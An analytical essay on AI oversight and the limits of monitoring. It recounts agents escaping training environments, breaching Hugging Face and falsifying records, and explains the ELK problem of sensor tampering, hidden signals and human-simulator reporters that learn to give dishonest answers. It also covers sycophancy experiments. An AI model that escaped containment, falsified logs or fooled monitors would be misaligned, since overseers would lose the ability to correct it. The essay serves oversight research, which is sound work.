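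OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was a fairly easy test, since the engineers knew what had gone wrong before they built the system. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In the summer, the same kind of discovery had taken weeks to reach anyone who acted on it.

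METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring system that OpenAI used until 21 July and found that about 10 per cent of the coding traffic it was supposed to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. False alarms also limit human review. Alerts from the most advanced training can wake somebody at any hour, but most others wait for working hours. This kind of monitoring also depends on reviewers still being able to follow models' reasoning, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that this has become substantially harder with GPT-6 Astra.

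To close the gap, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and widened its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Commercial competition gives companies a reason to put off such pauses, which may explain why areas that would be easy to monitor stay unmonitored until something goes wrong.

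### Single acts and well-timed acts

Spot checks offer little protection against an act that an AI system needs to commit only once. With k = 1, the chance of catching the act is qd, so an overseer who wants a 95 per cent chance must check at least 95 per cent of events, even if they recognise the act whenever they check it. Some acts also cannot be undone once they are caught. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, for example, but it could not make anyone who had read a private repository forget its contents. An AI system that copied itself to a computer outside its developer's control might also need to succeed only once.

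Such acts have to be checked before they happen. OpenAI offers a mode for its coding agent in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission, and blocks risky actions or asks the user before they go ahead. In preliminary experiments on records from the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. Advance review raises q to 100 per cent for a limited class of actions, but delays them. It works only if the overseer has put the right actions in that class, and a harmful act made up of many ordinary steps might never trigger it.

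Regular checks can fail if their timing is predictable. Suppose an inspector visits a site on a known date every 180 days, and some forbidden work takes 30 days and leaves no trace. Anyone who starts the work the day after a visit can finish before the next one with no chance of being caught. If the inspector instead picks a random day in each 180-day period, the chance that the visit falls during the work is 30/180, or about 17 per cent. The inspector makes the same number of visits, but the other side can no longer choose a time when the chance of being caught is zero. An AI model could exploit the same weakness by behaving well only when it suspects it is being tested.

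### Nuclear inspections in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors faced the same two problems long before AI companies did. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify it. Before 1991, inspectors visited the declared buildings about twice a year, mainly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors checked the declared material competently but checked almost nothing else.

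Iraq also tried to exploit the gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and build one weapon before inspectors, who came every six months, could raise the alarm. The Gulf War stopped the work.

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Within months they photographed trucks removing enrichment equipment from a military site and found documents on weapon design. They also began environmental sampling, wiping surfaces with clean cloths and sending the dust to a laboratory. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, so a particle that contains much more must have come from enriched material. Wider access raised q by opening up undeclared places.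 Sampling raised d because it could detect enriched material in a freshly cleaned room where an inspector would see nothing suspicious.

The IAEA then extended these methods to other countries. Its Model Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to declare much more of their nuclear industry, admit inspectors at short notice and allow sampling in more places. Some of the best results came from states that had not yet accepted it. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium on several occasions, although it had declared only one. In 2003, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in a workshop that Iran had refurbished before letting them take samples. Iran then admitted testing enrichment machines there with uranium.

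Even the wider inspections missed important things. Inspectors had four years of unusually free access in Iraq but learned of the crash programme only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. An Iranian exile group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's main enrichment plant in 2002. Informants were therefore an important supplement to inspections, and employees who report problems might play the same role at an AI company.

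Verification now costs the IAEA roughly 150 million euros a year, but the political difficulties have been greater. In 1991, Iraqi troops held an inspection team in a car park for four days to stop it leaving with documents. In 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty after inspectors demanded a special inspection. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998, and inspectors did not return for four years. In March 2003, they reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. They were right, but the United States and its allies were not persuaded and invaded less than two weeks later.

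OpenAI's earlier monitoring resembled the pre-1991 inspections because it concentrated on the company's coding agents while the trouble developed in its research systems. OpenAI could fix this more easily than the IAEA could, since a company can read its own logs without anyone's consent, but outside overseers need the company's permission. METR investigated a period OpenAI defined, using transcripts OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. OpenAI did supply more data when the investigators asked for it, and METR praised its openness. Without that cooperation, METR could not have read transcripts that OpenAI could have opened at any time.

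## The far side of the moon and other facts once out of reach

Anyone with the right access could have read OpenAI's logs or entered Iraq's undeclared buildings. Other facts seem out of everyone's reach. People have often felt sure that nobody could learn a particular fact, and some of the best-known examples became ordinary knowledge within a few decades. "Nobody can know that" meant something different in each case, and an overseer should respond differently to each meaning.

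### Comte and the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte, in *Cours de philosophie positive*, set out what astronomers could learn about the stars. He reasoned that people can study the stars only by sight, so they can never answer questions that don't come down to visual observation. He thought astronomers could work out the stars' shapes, distances, sizes and movements, but never their chemical composition or average temperatures. He also warned that anyone who draws the limits of knowledge in detail will almost certainly put them too near or too far. He expected astronomers to measure the distances of some stars soon, and Friedrich Bessel published the first reliable distance three years later.

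Comte was right that astronomers had only light to work with, though the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction* treats the passage as a plain mistake. He underestimated how much they could learn from light. Each element absorbs and emits light at its own wavelengths, which appear as lines when a prism spreads the light out. According to Hearnshaw's *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (2010), Joseph Fraunhofer had studied such lines in the Sun and a few bright stars by 1823, and Comte had evidently not read him. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff matched two of the Sun's dark lines with the bright lines of sodium in his laboratory. By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of about 50 stars. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, four of them wrongly. Astronomers couldn't work out how much of each element a star contains until the middle of the twentieth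 century, because doing so required a theory of the atom.

Fraunhofer's results already depended on the composition of the stars. Taken literally, the definitions given earlier would therefore count that composition as monitored, although nobody at the time could have read it from the spectral lines. The definitions should require not only an instrument but also someone who can tell which state of the world a result points to. In the terms used for spot checks, astronomers had coverage but a recognition rate of zero. Comte was right that nobody in 1835 could find out what stars consist of, and his only mistake was to conclude that nobody ever could.

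He also gave an early version of the traces reply, arguing that people need to know only about things that can act on them, and that anything that acts on them will sooner or later give them a way to know about it. That is a weak guarantee for an overseer because the delay can be long, as it was with bacteria, which killed people for thousands of years before anyone connected them with disease.

### Four kinds of barrier

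In *Experience and Prediction*, the philosopher of science Reichenbach (1938) separated three senses of "possible". Something is technically possible if people have the power to do it, such as bridging the Hudson. It is physically possible if it breaks no law of nature, as with a bridge across the Atlantic. It is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A visit to the Sun is logically possible, although the traveller would burn up on the way, but a railway without rails is not. Reichenbach applied these senses to the method of checking a claim, not to the thing claimed. For example, "Hercules can carry the globe on his shoulders" would be easy to check if Hercules were present and tried to do it.

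Reichenbach did not treat cost as a separate barrier, but overseers have to, because money can remove it without any new invention.

| Barrier | A measurement it blocks | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Watching what a system does while nothing is watching it | Nothing |
| Physical | Seeing what a probe near Saturn is doing this minute | Nothing; the signal arrives more than an hour late |
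| Technical | Photographing the far side of the moon in 1936 | An invention |
| Economic | Investigating a million agent transcripts at $300 each, roughly METR's cost in July | $300 million, or a cheaper reader |

The moon example comes from the British philosopher Ayer (1952), in *Language, Truth, and Logic*, first published in 1936. The moon always keeps nearly the same face towards the Earth, and Ayer wrote that he could not check whether there were mountains on the other side because nobody had invented a rocket to take him there. In October 1959 the uncrewed Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed most of that side, including mountains.

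People tend to judge a measurement impossible because they have only one method in mind, and then another method works. Reichenbach imagined measuring the mid-Atlantic tide by dropping a plumb line from a bridge, and his example put the tide at about ten metres. Satellites now measure the tide by radar, and in the open ocean it is usually less than one metre. An overseer who calls a fact inaccessible is claiming that no feasible method can reach it, including methods nobody has thought of yet, so the label should stay provisional unless the barrier is logical or physical.

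Over long periods, this history supports the argument that more sensors will help. It is less helpful to an overseer who has to decide this year whether to release an AI system. Twenty-four years passed between Comte's claim that we could never learn what stars are made of and Kirchhoff's discovery of sodium in the sun, and the overseer can't use an instrument that won't exist until the 2050s.

### The meaninglessness reply

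According to the meaninglessness reply, a claim that no observation could settle has no meaning, so there is nothing in it to fear. The reply comes from logical positivism, a movement of the 1920s and 1930s whose members wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics. Ayer held that a sentence is factually meaningful to someone only if that person knows which observations would lead them to accept or reject it. As an example, he took a sentence from the philosopher F. H. Bradley about whether "the Absolute" enters into evolution and progress, and pointed out that nobody can conceive of an observation that would bear on it.

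Moritz Schlick, who founded the Vienna Circle of positivists, gave a clearer example in "Positivism and Realism", an essay reprinted in the anthology *Logical Positivism*. Suppose someone claims that every electron contains a nucleus that never has any outside effect. If you ask what would be different without the nucleus, they have to answer that nothing would. Schlick concluded that they had not said anything. A sceptic can ask the same question of anyone who fears hidden AI influence. If the influence would never change anything anyone could observe, it is hard to see what they are afraid of.

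But few people have that fear. They worry about copied passwords, secret accounts and agreements between AI systems, all of which an observer in the right place could detect. Ayer's test requires only that somebody could check a claim in principle, which is why a claim about mountains on the far side of the moon passed it 23 years before anyone saw them. Claims about unmonitored facts therefore all pass the test, and so do claims about facts behind a technical or economic barrier.

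Schlick counted even more claims as meaningful. In "Meaning and Verification" (1936), abridged in Fieser's *Logical Positivism* (2008), he argued that a claim about the far side of the moon would keep its meaning even if the laws of nature made the journey impossible. If meaning depended on what people could actually check, they could never declare a sentence meaningless, because somebody might find a way to check it later. He therefore held that a claim is meaningless only if checking it is logically impossible. Anything that is logically impossible to check in Schlick's sense has no effects, so it could not threaten human control. The meaninglessness reply is correct about such things, but the argument about hidden influence was never about them. The reply seems to answer that argument only if the sceptic confuses "nobody could check this in principle" with "nobody can check this now".

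Ayer saw that nobody can conclusively verify a general law such as "arsenic is poisonous", so his test of meaning required only that observations be relevant to a claim. In his first precise version, a sentence counted as meaningful if adding it to some other premises let you deduce an observation that you couldn't deduce from those premises alone. The lecture notes *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) set out Isaiah Berlin's objection. If we add the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" to the sentence "the Absolute is lazy", we can deduce "this is red". We can't deduce that from the premise alone, so the nonsensical sentence "the Absolute is lazy" counts as meaningful.

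Ayer's second version restricted the extra premises to sentences that were true by definition or had already passed the test. The logician Alonzo Church defeated this one too. Let p, q and r be observation sentences, none of which implies another, let s be any sentence at all, and consider

(not-p and q) or (r and not-s).

1. Together with p, this formula yields r, which p alone does not. The formula therefore passes the test and may serve as a premise.
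2. Together with s, the formula yields q. If the formula alone does not yield q, then s has added something observable and passes.
3. If the formula alone does yield q, then "r and not-s" must yield q. Since r alone does not, not-s passes, and Ayer's rules then admit s as well.

Ayer's test lets every sentence through, so a sceptic has no working version of it for dismissing a particular worry as meaningless. Reichenbach thought that choosing a criterion of meaning was a decision and could not be true or false. People can decide not to call a claim meaningful, but that does not change what an AI system can do.

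### A chocolate cake in the Sun

Some claims about ordinary matter are untestable. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky (2012) gives the example of the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. He argues that nobody will ever be able to test this claim, but that it is still meaningful, and false, because it describes an arrangement the particles could have taken but did not.

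A rough calculation with standard figures for the Sun shows that the cake could not have been detected from Earth. The centre of the Sun releases about 280 watts per cubic metre, mostly as heat that takes many thousands of years to reach the surface and loses any pattern on the way. It also releases neutrinos, particles that fly straight out. A one-litre cake that lasted a second would have displaced gas that emits about 130 billion neutrinos per second, of which about 60 would have hit the Earth. About 8 × 10²⁸ solar neutrinos hit the Earth every second, and that number varies at random by about 3 × 10¹⁴ from one second to the next, so even a perfect detector the size of the Earth could not have noticed that 60 were missing.

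The example refutes the view that a claim needs a feasible test to have meaning. Ayer and Schlick would still have counted the claim about the cake as meaningful, because they could say what an indestructible observer at the centre of the Sun would have seen. Yudkowsky proposes a different rule, that a meaningful statement must be about things you can reach from yourself by following causes and effects in either direction. The Sun warms us, and its centre keeps it hot, so the centre is part of our world even if we never detect most events there. Some commenters on his post objected that causes and effects belong to our descriptions of the world and not to the world itself.

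Nobody looked for the cake, but everyone is sure there was none because general laws make such an event extremely improbable. Reichenbach based his final account of meaning on this kind of case, holding that a sentence has meaning if it is physically possible to give it a probability. But overseers have no comparable law about AI systems. If a model's conduct leaves no usable evidence, no law of physics makes misconduct improbable, and a training process that rewards undetected cheating makes it more likely.

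### Observable but never observed

Calling a fact unmonitored assumes that it could be observed even if nobody ever looks. Philosophers of science have argued over a similar idea since Bas van Fraassen published *The Scientific Image* in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are true about everything observable, whether or not anyone ever observes it, and that accepting a theory does not require believing what it implies about unobservable things. Roughly, a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it if it were present to us. He counts only observation with the unaided senses, so the moons of Jupiter qualify, because an astronaut could go and look at them, but a virus under an electron microscope does not.

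Some critics asked why a cautious person should go beyond what people have actually observed. Van Fraassen and Bradley Monton replied that scientists who stopped there would have no scientific reason to run an experiment that produces something new. Similarly, an auditor who aimed only to be right about the accounts she had already opened would have no reason to open another.

Paul Churchland had a different objection to the category. He pointed out that distant things count as observable and tiny things don't only because people happen to be able to change their position but not their size. He imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope over the left eye, who would count viruses among the things they see. Van Fraassen answered that we could either admit these humanoids to our community, which would make viruses observable, or treat the humanoids as reliable instruments.

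Overseers should side with Churchland about size and distance. People may miss an AI agent's act because it happened in another country, took a microsecond, or lies somewhere in ten million lines of text. All three are matters of equipment and money, and the limits of human eyesight have no special standing. But anyone who relies on AI reviewers does face van Fraassen's choice between treating them as colleagues and treating them as instruments. In a later exchange, he considered new members of a community who report things that the old members cannot see. The old members can check any reports that instruments can duplicate, but he thinks they may reasonably withhold belief from reports that instruments cannot duplicate and that conflict with an accepted theory. An overseer who follows this policy may ignore a true warning from an AI reviewer because nobody can confirm it.

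James Ladyman objected that calling an unobserved thing observable means saying what would have happened if somebody had been there, and such claims seem to commit a strict empiricist to facts about unrealised possibilities. Monton and van Fraassen replied that ordinary facts about how Jupiter's moons and human beings are constituted settle whether the moons are observable. Ladyman answered that, for a thing nobody ever observes, such facts suffice only if real laws of nature connect them, which van Fraassen does not want to assume. Paul Dicken suggested that an empiricist could rely on claims about what is observable without believing them.

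Companies often say "we would have caught it if we had looked." That is a counterfactual claim and needs evidence, which an overseer can gather without settling whether laws of nature are real. The overseer can plant a known fault and see whether the inspectors find it, or replay an old incident through a new monitoring system, as OpenAI did with the July break-in. Without such trials, the overseer is guessing when it says that an area could be monitored but isn't.

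Rynasiewicz (1984), in *Observability*, rejects the category of the observable. He argues that objects and events are either observed or unobserved, and are not observable or unobservable in addition. He does not object that the line between observable and unobservable is arbitrary or depends on theory. An overseer who took this view would record only what somebody had checked and what nobody had, and would not be reassured by a log that could be read but hadn't been. This is a healthy attitude to past failures but a poor guide to next year's budget, because the overseer still has to decide which unchecked places are worth paying to inspect. The definitions used here avoid part of the dispute because they tie "unmonitored" to a particular overseer and date.

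### Neptune, Vulcan and the uses of theory

People sometimes learn about a thing before they can observe it. By the 1840s Uranus had drifted from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle pointed the Berlin observatory's telescope at the place Le Verrier had named and found Neptune within about one degree of it. Astronomers in Paris had recorded the planet in 1795 but had mistaken it for a star.

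Schlick thought that one could infer a planet from disturbances in another planet's orbit with as much certainty as from seeing it in a telescope. Le Verrier's next attempt after Neptune suggests otherwise. Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's laws predicted, and in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, later named Vulcan, to account for it. Several observers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy, 43 arcseconds a century, with a new theory of gravity. Before anyone searched, the case for Vulcan looked much like the case for Neptune. Reichenbach argued that observations give an inferred fact some probability but never entail it, because the fact also has consequences that nobody has checked.

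His own example has aged in the same way. He noted that nobody could put a thermometer in the centre of the Sun, but that physicists had used sunlight and atomic theory to calculate a temperature of forty million degrees there. The inference was worth making, though the result was more than twice the modern figure of about fifteen million.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes astronomers who have excellent predictions but no theory. A model trained on the positions of Uranus might contain a quantity that tracks Neptune, but the astronomers would not know to ask about it. They could reward the model's explanations only for sounding plausible.

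The discovery of Neptune suggests a partial remedy. Le Verrier's explanation predicted where the planet would be, and Galle confirmed it in one night. Developers could likewise reward an AI model for explanations that yield surprising predictions, once people have checked that the predictions are correct. An explanation written only to please its readers would usually fail this test. The remedy works only where people can check an explanation's consequences, so it does not solve the King Lear problem of how a model would behave with power over its overseers.

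Flint concludes that people need to understand how a model works inside. He contrasts searching for a system that scores well with designing one. Aeroplanes and toothbrushes are designed, and their makers can explain why they should work. An engineer who knows the load on a bridge and the strength of its steel can calculate the stress inside a girder without putting a sensor there. Developers who found a model by searching cannot similarly calculate from its scores how it will behave where nobody is looking.

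In the comments, Christiano agreed that the record of design in other fields is a reason for hope, but said that in AI, search was beating it badly. He thought AI systems might eventually do the designing and narrow the gap, but meanwhile he preferred to prepare for a world that relies on search. Another commenter raised a harder problem. Even if people designed an AI system and understood every part of it when they switched it on, it would contain ideas that nobody had put there once it had read a book. Its designers would again have to find out what it had learned.

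## A vault whose sensors have been tampered with

Galle's observation settled whether Neptune existed partly because nobody had tampered with his telescope. An overseer cannot always assume the same about instruments that an AI system can reach. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit that Christiano founded, described a thought experiment about this problem, in which an AI system guards a diamond and the cameras may show the diamond in place even if it is gone.

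### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault, which has so many sensors and mechanical defences that no person could operate them all, so an AI system does. Its main component is a predictor, a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record as a result. The system tries many series of actions on the predictor, estimates how people would rate each predicted video, and carries out a series whose video it expects them to rate highly.

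People like videos in which the diamond stays on its pedestal. Some series of actions produce such a video by stopping a thief. Others let the thief take the diamond, then put a glass copy in its place or hang a picture of the room in front of the camera. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge by the video, which does not favor protecting the diamond over faking the picture.

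But the predictor has to treat these cases differently. It can predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft only if something in its calculations represents the copy or the picture. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows in cases like these. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally and consider only clear cases, where the question is about something concrete, the model understands the words, and it correctly predicts an event's effects while answering that the event didn't happen.

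Developers could ask the system itself by attaching a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple situations in which people know the right answer, including some clumsy attempts at tampering. Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor has calculated about the diamond. A human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the actions.

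| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops the thief | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A crude picture fails to hide the theft | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A perfect picture hides the theft | Safe | Gone | Safe |

Training cannot usefully include the last row, because people would give the wrong answer. On the other rows, both reporters earn the same score. If graders also make predictable mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it repeats them. The human simulator is a more exact version of the instrumental policy that Christiano described in 2020.

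The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a training method that would work however the AI turned out. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to describe a possible world in which it would fail. One such world, even an improbable one, is enough to reject the method. When ARC invited outside proposals, it said that every method it had thought of failed in some such case, and that these cases "may or may not come up in practice".

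### Three ways to add sensors

The simplest version of the more-sensors reply is to install extra cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it, because it may fail against an AI with sophisticated enough plans and it leaves people in a permanent contest with the AI they put in charge of the diamond. Other researchers proposed cleverer versions, and Christiano answered them in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*.

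Suppose overseers hold some sensors back. They put a scale under the pedestal, never ask the AI to predict its readings, and show the readings to the people who label the training examples. A picture in front of the camera would not fool the scale, so the labels would sometimes reveal tampering that the video hides. Christiano's counterexample is a human simulator that predicts every sensor, including the hidden ones, and answers as a person with all the readings would. The AI might notice the scale, or guess from the developers' past habits where they would put one. It can allow for a hidden sensor without being certain that one exists. According to the forum post *some hacky elk ideas*, holding sensors back works best when they record a kind of data that the other sensors ignore, and when faking that data takes entirely separate work. A scale meets these conditions better than another camera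 would.

Overseers could also use sensors that nobody has built. They would place real sensors at random, train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description, and then use the model to predict readings for thousands of imaginary ones. But the model was trained only on descriptions of real sensors. If it can detect that a described sensor does not exist, it may treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, and its prediction could be worthless. Even a sensible prediction might not help. An AI that looks for sensors and tampers with all it finds would have tampered with the imaginary one too, had it existed, so the correct prediction is a false reading. Christiano's extreme case is a swarm of tiny machines that replace everything in the room with copies and respond to any test as the originals would, for example by making a cracking sound and producing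 a yolk when someone breaks an egg.

The remaining proposal is to experiment afterwards. A person who believes the diamond is safe asks another AI to design a test that would prove them wrong, perhaps by guiding them through building an X-ray machine. This fails if the vault's AI has also corrupted the equipment used to run the test or record its result. The AI that designs the test could also tamper with it to produce alarming results when nothing is wrong with the vault.

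Overseers might respond by trusting only short experiments, because they expect exposing old tampering to take less work than faking it. Christiano describes a case where this fails. Suppose tampering that takes an AI 10N + 100 steps can be exposed in N steps. Exposing 200 steps of tampering then takes 10 steps, and exposing 2,100 takes 200. But an AI could fake the signs of tampering in an untouched room in little more than 100 steps, so the room with 2,100 steps of tampering would look less suspicious than the untouched one.

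Christiano writes that he is "only claiming that these failures are possible". He thinks estimating their probability would be interesting, but he doesn't try to. He also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a method, which makes sense for a researcher who wants one that will work on any future AI. An overseer deciding whether to buy a scale needs to know whether it would catch a particular system. One possible exception disproves the claim that more sensors can close every gap in oversight, but it doesn't show that the scale would fail to catch that system.

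Known cases of tampering fall far short of Christiano's swarm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face managed to falsify only small parts of their record. Extra independent records are useful against tampering this limited, but they stop helping once an AI system can find and alter instruments faster than people can add them. At that point the theft is no longer just unmonitored but inaccessible to oversight. Losing trustworthy instruments would threaten human control in a way that losing a diamond would not, because people would no longer know when they needed to correct the system.

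### Whether the AI is equally blind

An AI can know about a theft that no instrument reveals to people, because the AI chose the plan. A sceptic may give the equal-blindness reply, that if no instrument reveals the theft to people, none reveals it to the AI either, and the AI cannot exploit what it cannot detect. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the AI's advantage with an operator who tries to fool an observer of similar intelligence. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. The observer studies the same video and the same actions, but thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, checks those, and finds nothing wrong, because only the operator knows to look at flaw 9.

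Even an AI that did not make the plan may know more than people do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a variable observable for a decision-maker who receives its value directly, and latent otherwise. Whether a variable is latent therefore depends on the decision-maker and the time. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until September 1846, when Galle pointed the right telescope at the right place and it became observable for him. Similarly, an AI with instruments that its overseers lack can observe variables that are latent for them.

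Sharing instruments does not make the parties equal either. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that carries a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. A human operator receives everything the drone's AI receives, but cannot make sense of the LiDAR's clouds of points. The sizes and shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, but the AI can guess them much better. The equal-blindness reply holds only for facts that leave no usable evidence for anyone, such as the arrangement of a litre of gas at the centre of the Sun.

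The sceptic has a better argument, which starts from what the AI needs. A system that goes on acting in the world must have working sensors and motors. If people check the vault through the AI's own sensors and motors, tampering that defeats the check should cripple the AI as well. The Alignment Research Center post anticipates this argument, and Christiano gives three ways in which it could fail:

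- The AI may have built other tools, or copies of itself, and no longer depend on its original equipment.
- It may tamper in a way that keeps the information for itself, for example by hiding the true picture in the finest digits of an innocent-looking video.
- It may have a reason to tamper even though doing so leaves it less able to act.

Overseers could find evidence of the first two. New tools take materials and computing power, and an analyst who suspected a hidden signal could search the raw video for it. The last needs no extra equipment, since a system that cares only about what the camera shows has no further use for a working camera. The diamond would be lost, but a system that has blinded itself is badly placed to gain influence afterwards. The sceptic's argument is therefore a reason to worry less about an AI that can observe the world only through sensors it shares with people.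 It offers little reassurance about AI agents that can rent computers and start copies of themselves.

### Friedl and colleagues' theorems

Friedl and colleagues formalize the ELK problem with causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for decisions and scores. In the vault example, Y is the diamond's true state, D is the AI's answer, and E is the evaluator's best guess about Y. The AI scores 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. If Y is latent for the evaluator, the score can depend on the diamond only through the evidence the evaluator sees.

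An answer is truthful if D = Y, and honest if D is the value of Y that the AI considers most probable, given everything it observes. A football referee can likewise be honest without being truthful. If his linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time and he repeats one of their rare mistakes, his call is honest but wrong. The same is true of a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes.

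The goal of ELK is honesty, but developers cannot reward it directly because they cannot see an AI's beliefs. They can reward true answers where they can check them. An AI rewarded this way does best by giving its best guess, which is the honest answer. Under Theorem 4.1, in suitable environments, if the AI's observations are enough to settle Y and the AI is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding truth becomes difficult when the evaluator can be wrong.

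Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will say. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the diamond has gone, and a 95 per cent chance that the evaluator will judge it safe. Answering "gone" earns an average of 0.05 points, and answering "safe" earns 0.95. Every AI that maximises its score will therefore answer "safe", which is dishonest. Random mistakes do less harm, because if an evaluator who otherwise knows the truth presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time, the AI's best guess about the verdict is still its best guess about the diamond.

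Theorem 5.2 grants developers an evaluator who makes no mistakes at all during training, but would make one in some situation outside it. The argument has four steps:

1. During training the evaluator is always right, so "match the truth" and "match the evaluator" reward the same behaviour.
2. An AI that always tries to match the evaluator therefore gets a perfect training score.
3. The training method is indifferent between AIs with perfect scores, so it may produce this one.
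4. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this AI gives the evaluator's wrong answer, even if it has an accurate model of the world.

The perfect picture in the vault is such a situation. Friedl and colleagues call the resulting AI an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator might be a program or another AI instead of a person.

Theorem 5.1 relies on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that an agent must have learned how its surroundings work if it adapts perfectly to every change in them. The result holds for almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the state of the world and the decision does not change what determines its score. These conditions suit a system that only answers questions, but not one that also operates the vault. Theorem 5.2 does not need them.

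The framework also assumes that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables, so that "diamond" means the same to both. ARC considers possible differences between human and machine concepts a central difficulty of ELK, so the real problem may be harder in this respect than the one the theorems cover.

Theorem 5.2 depends mainly on the idea of indifference. A method is indifferent between two AIs if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem therefore limits what developers can be sure of, and has no bearing on how often training goes wrong. It is consistent with a method that produces an honest AI 999 times in 1,000, and with one that never does. The "impossibility" in the paper's title means that methods that judge an AI only by its behaviour cannot guarantee an honest AI.

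### What the theorems leave open

In practice, training methods favor some of the AIs that would earn a perfect score over others. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and honest reporting might be the simpler rule. They try to make honest reporting more likely by telling a model, in each training prompt, how reliable its evaluator is. Once the model is in use, they tell it that the evaluator is excellent and hope that it behaves accordingly.

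In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, and training often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. The rate of false agreement was 47.9 per cent after ordinary training and averaged 21.6 per cent after training with correct descriptions of the evaluator. Across nine runs that differed only in their random starting point, six models learned to follow the description and three stayed as sycophantic as before. Those three may simply have failed to learn, but a developer with one run and no way to check the sums would not know which kind of model it had produced.

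In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted text. Their method raised the model's rate of even-handed answers from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent, though the rate had been 82.0 per cent before any slanted training.

Developers can also look for training examples that a human simulator would get wrong. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a model to take on an honest second persona, is based on this idea. If someone who saw only a model's output could have written the training data, the model will most easily learn to imitate that person. The researchers therefore tell another model which hidden instructions were behind each response, then have it write the data. Christiano and colleagues had considered a similar approach, in which the operator who tampers with the camera supplies the labels instead of the observer. Their counterexample is a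 reporter that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. It would find flaw 9, and pass, but it would miss an attack that used a property of transistors that no human understands.

Training could also take account of how an AI arrives at its answers. Theorem 5.2 does not rule this out, because a method that examines a model's internal calculations can prefer one AI to another even when they behave identically. Friedl and colleagues leave such methods to future work. ARC had already concluded in 2021 that information beyond behaviour was probably necessary, and Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of using it:

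- They could penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But if the predictor's view of the world is vast and strange enough, the dictionary could be the longer of the two.
- They could penalise reporters that wait for the predictor to finish its video, since a direct translator can look up the diamond before then. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera perfectly, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, though not yet certain that it will be stolen. A reporter that answers as soon as it can predict people's belief will say "safe".

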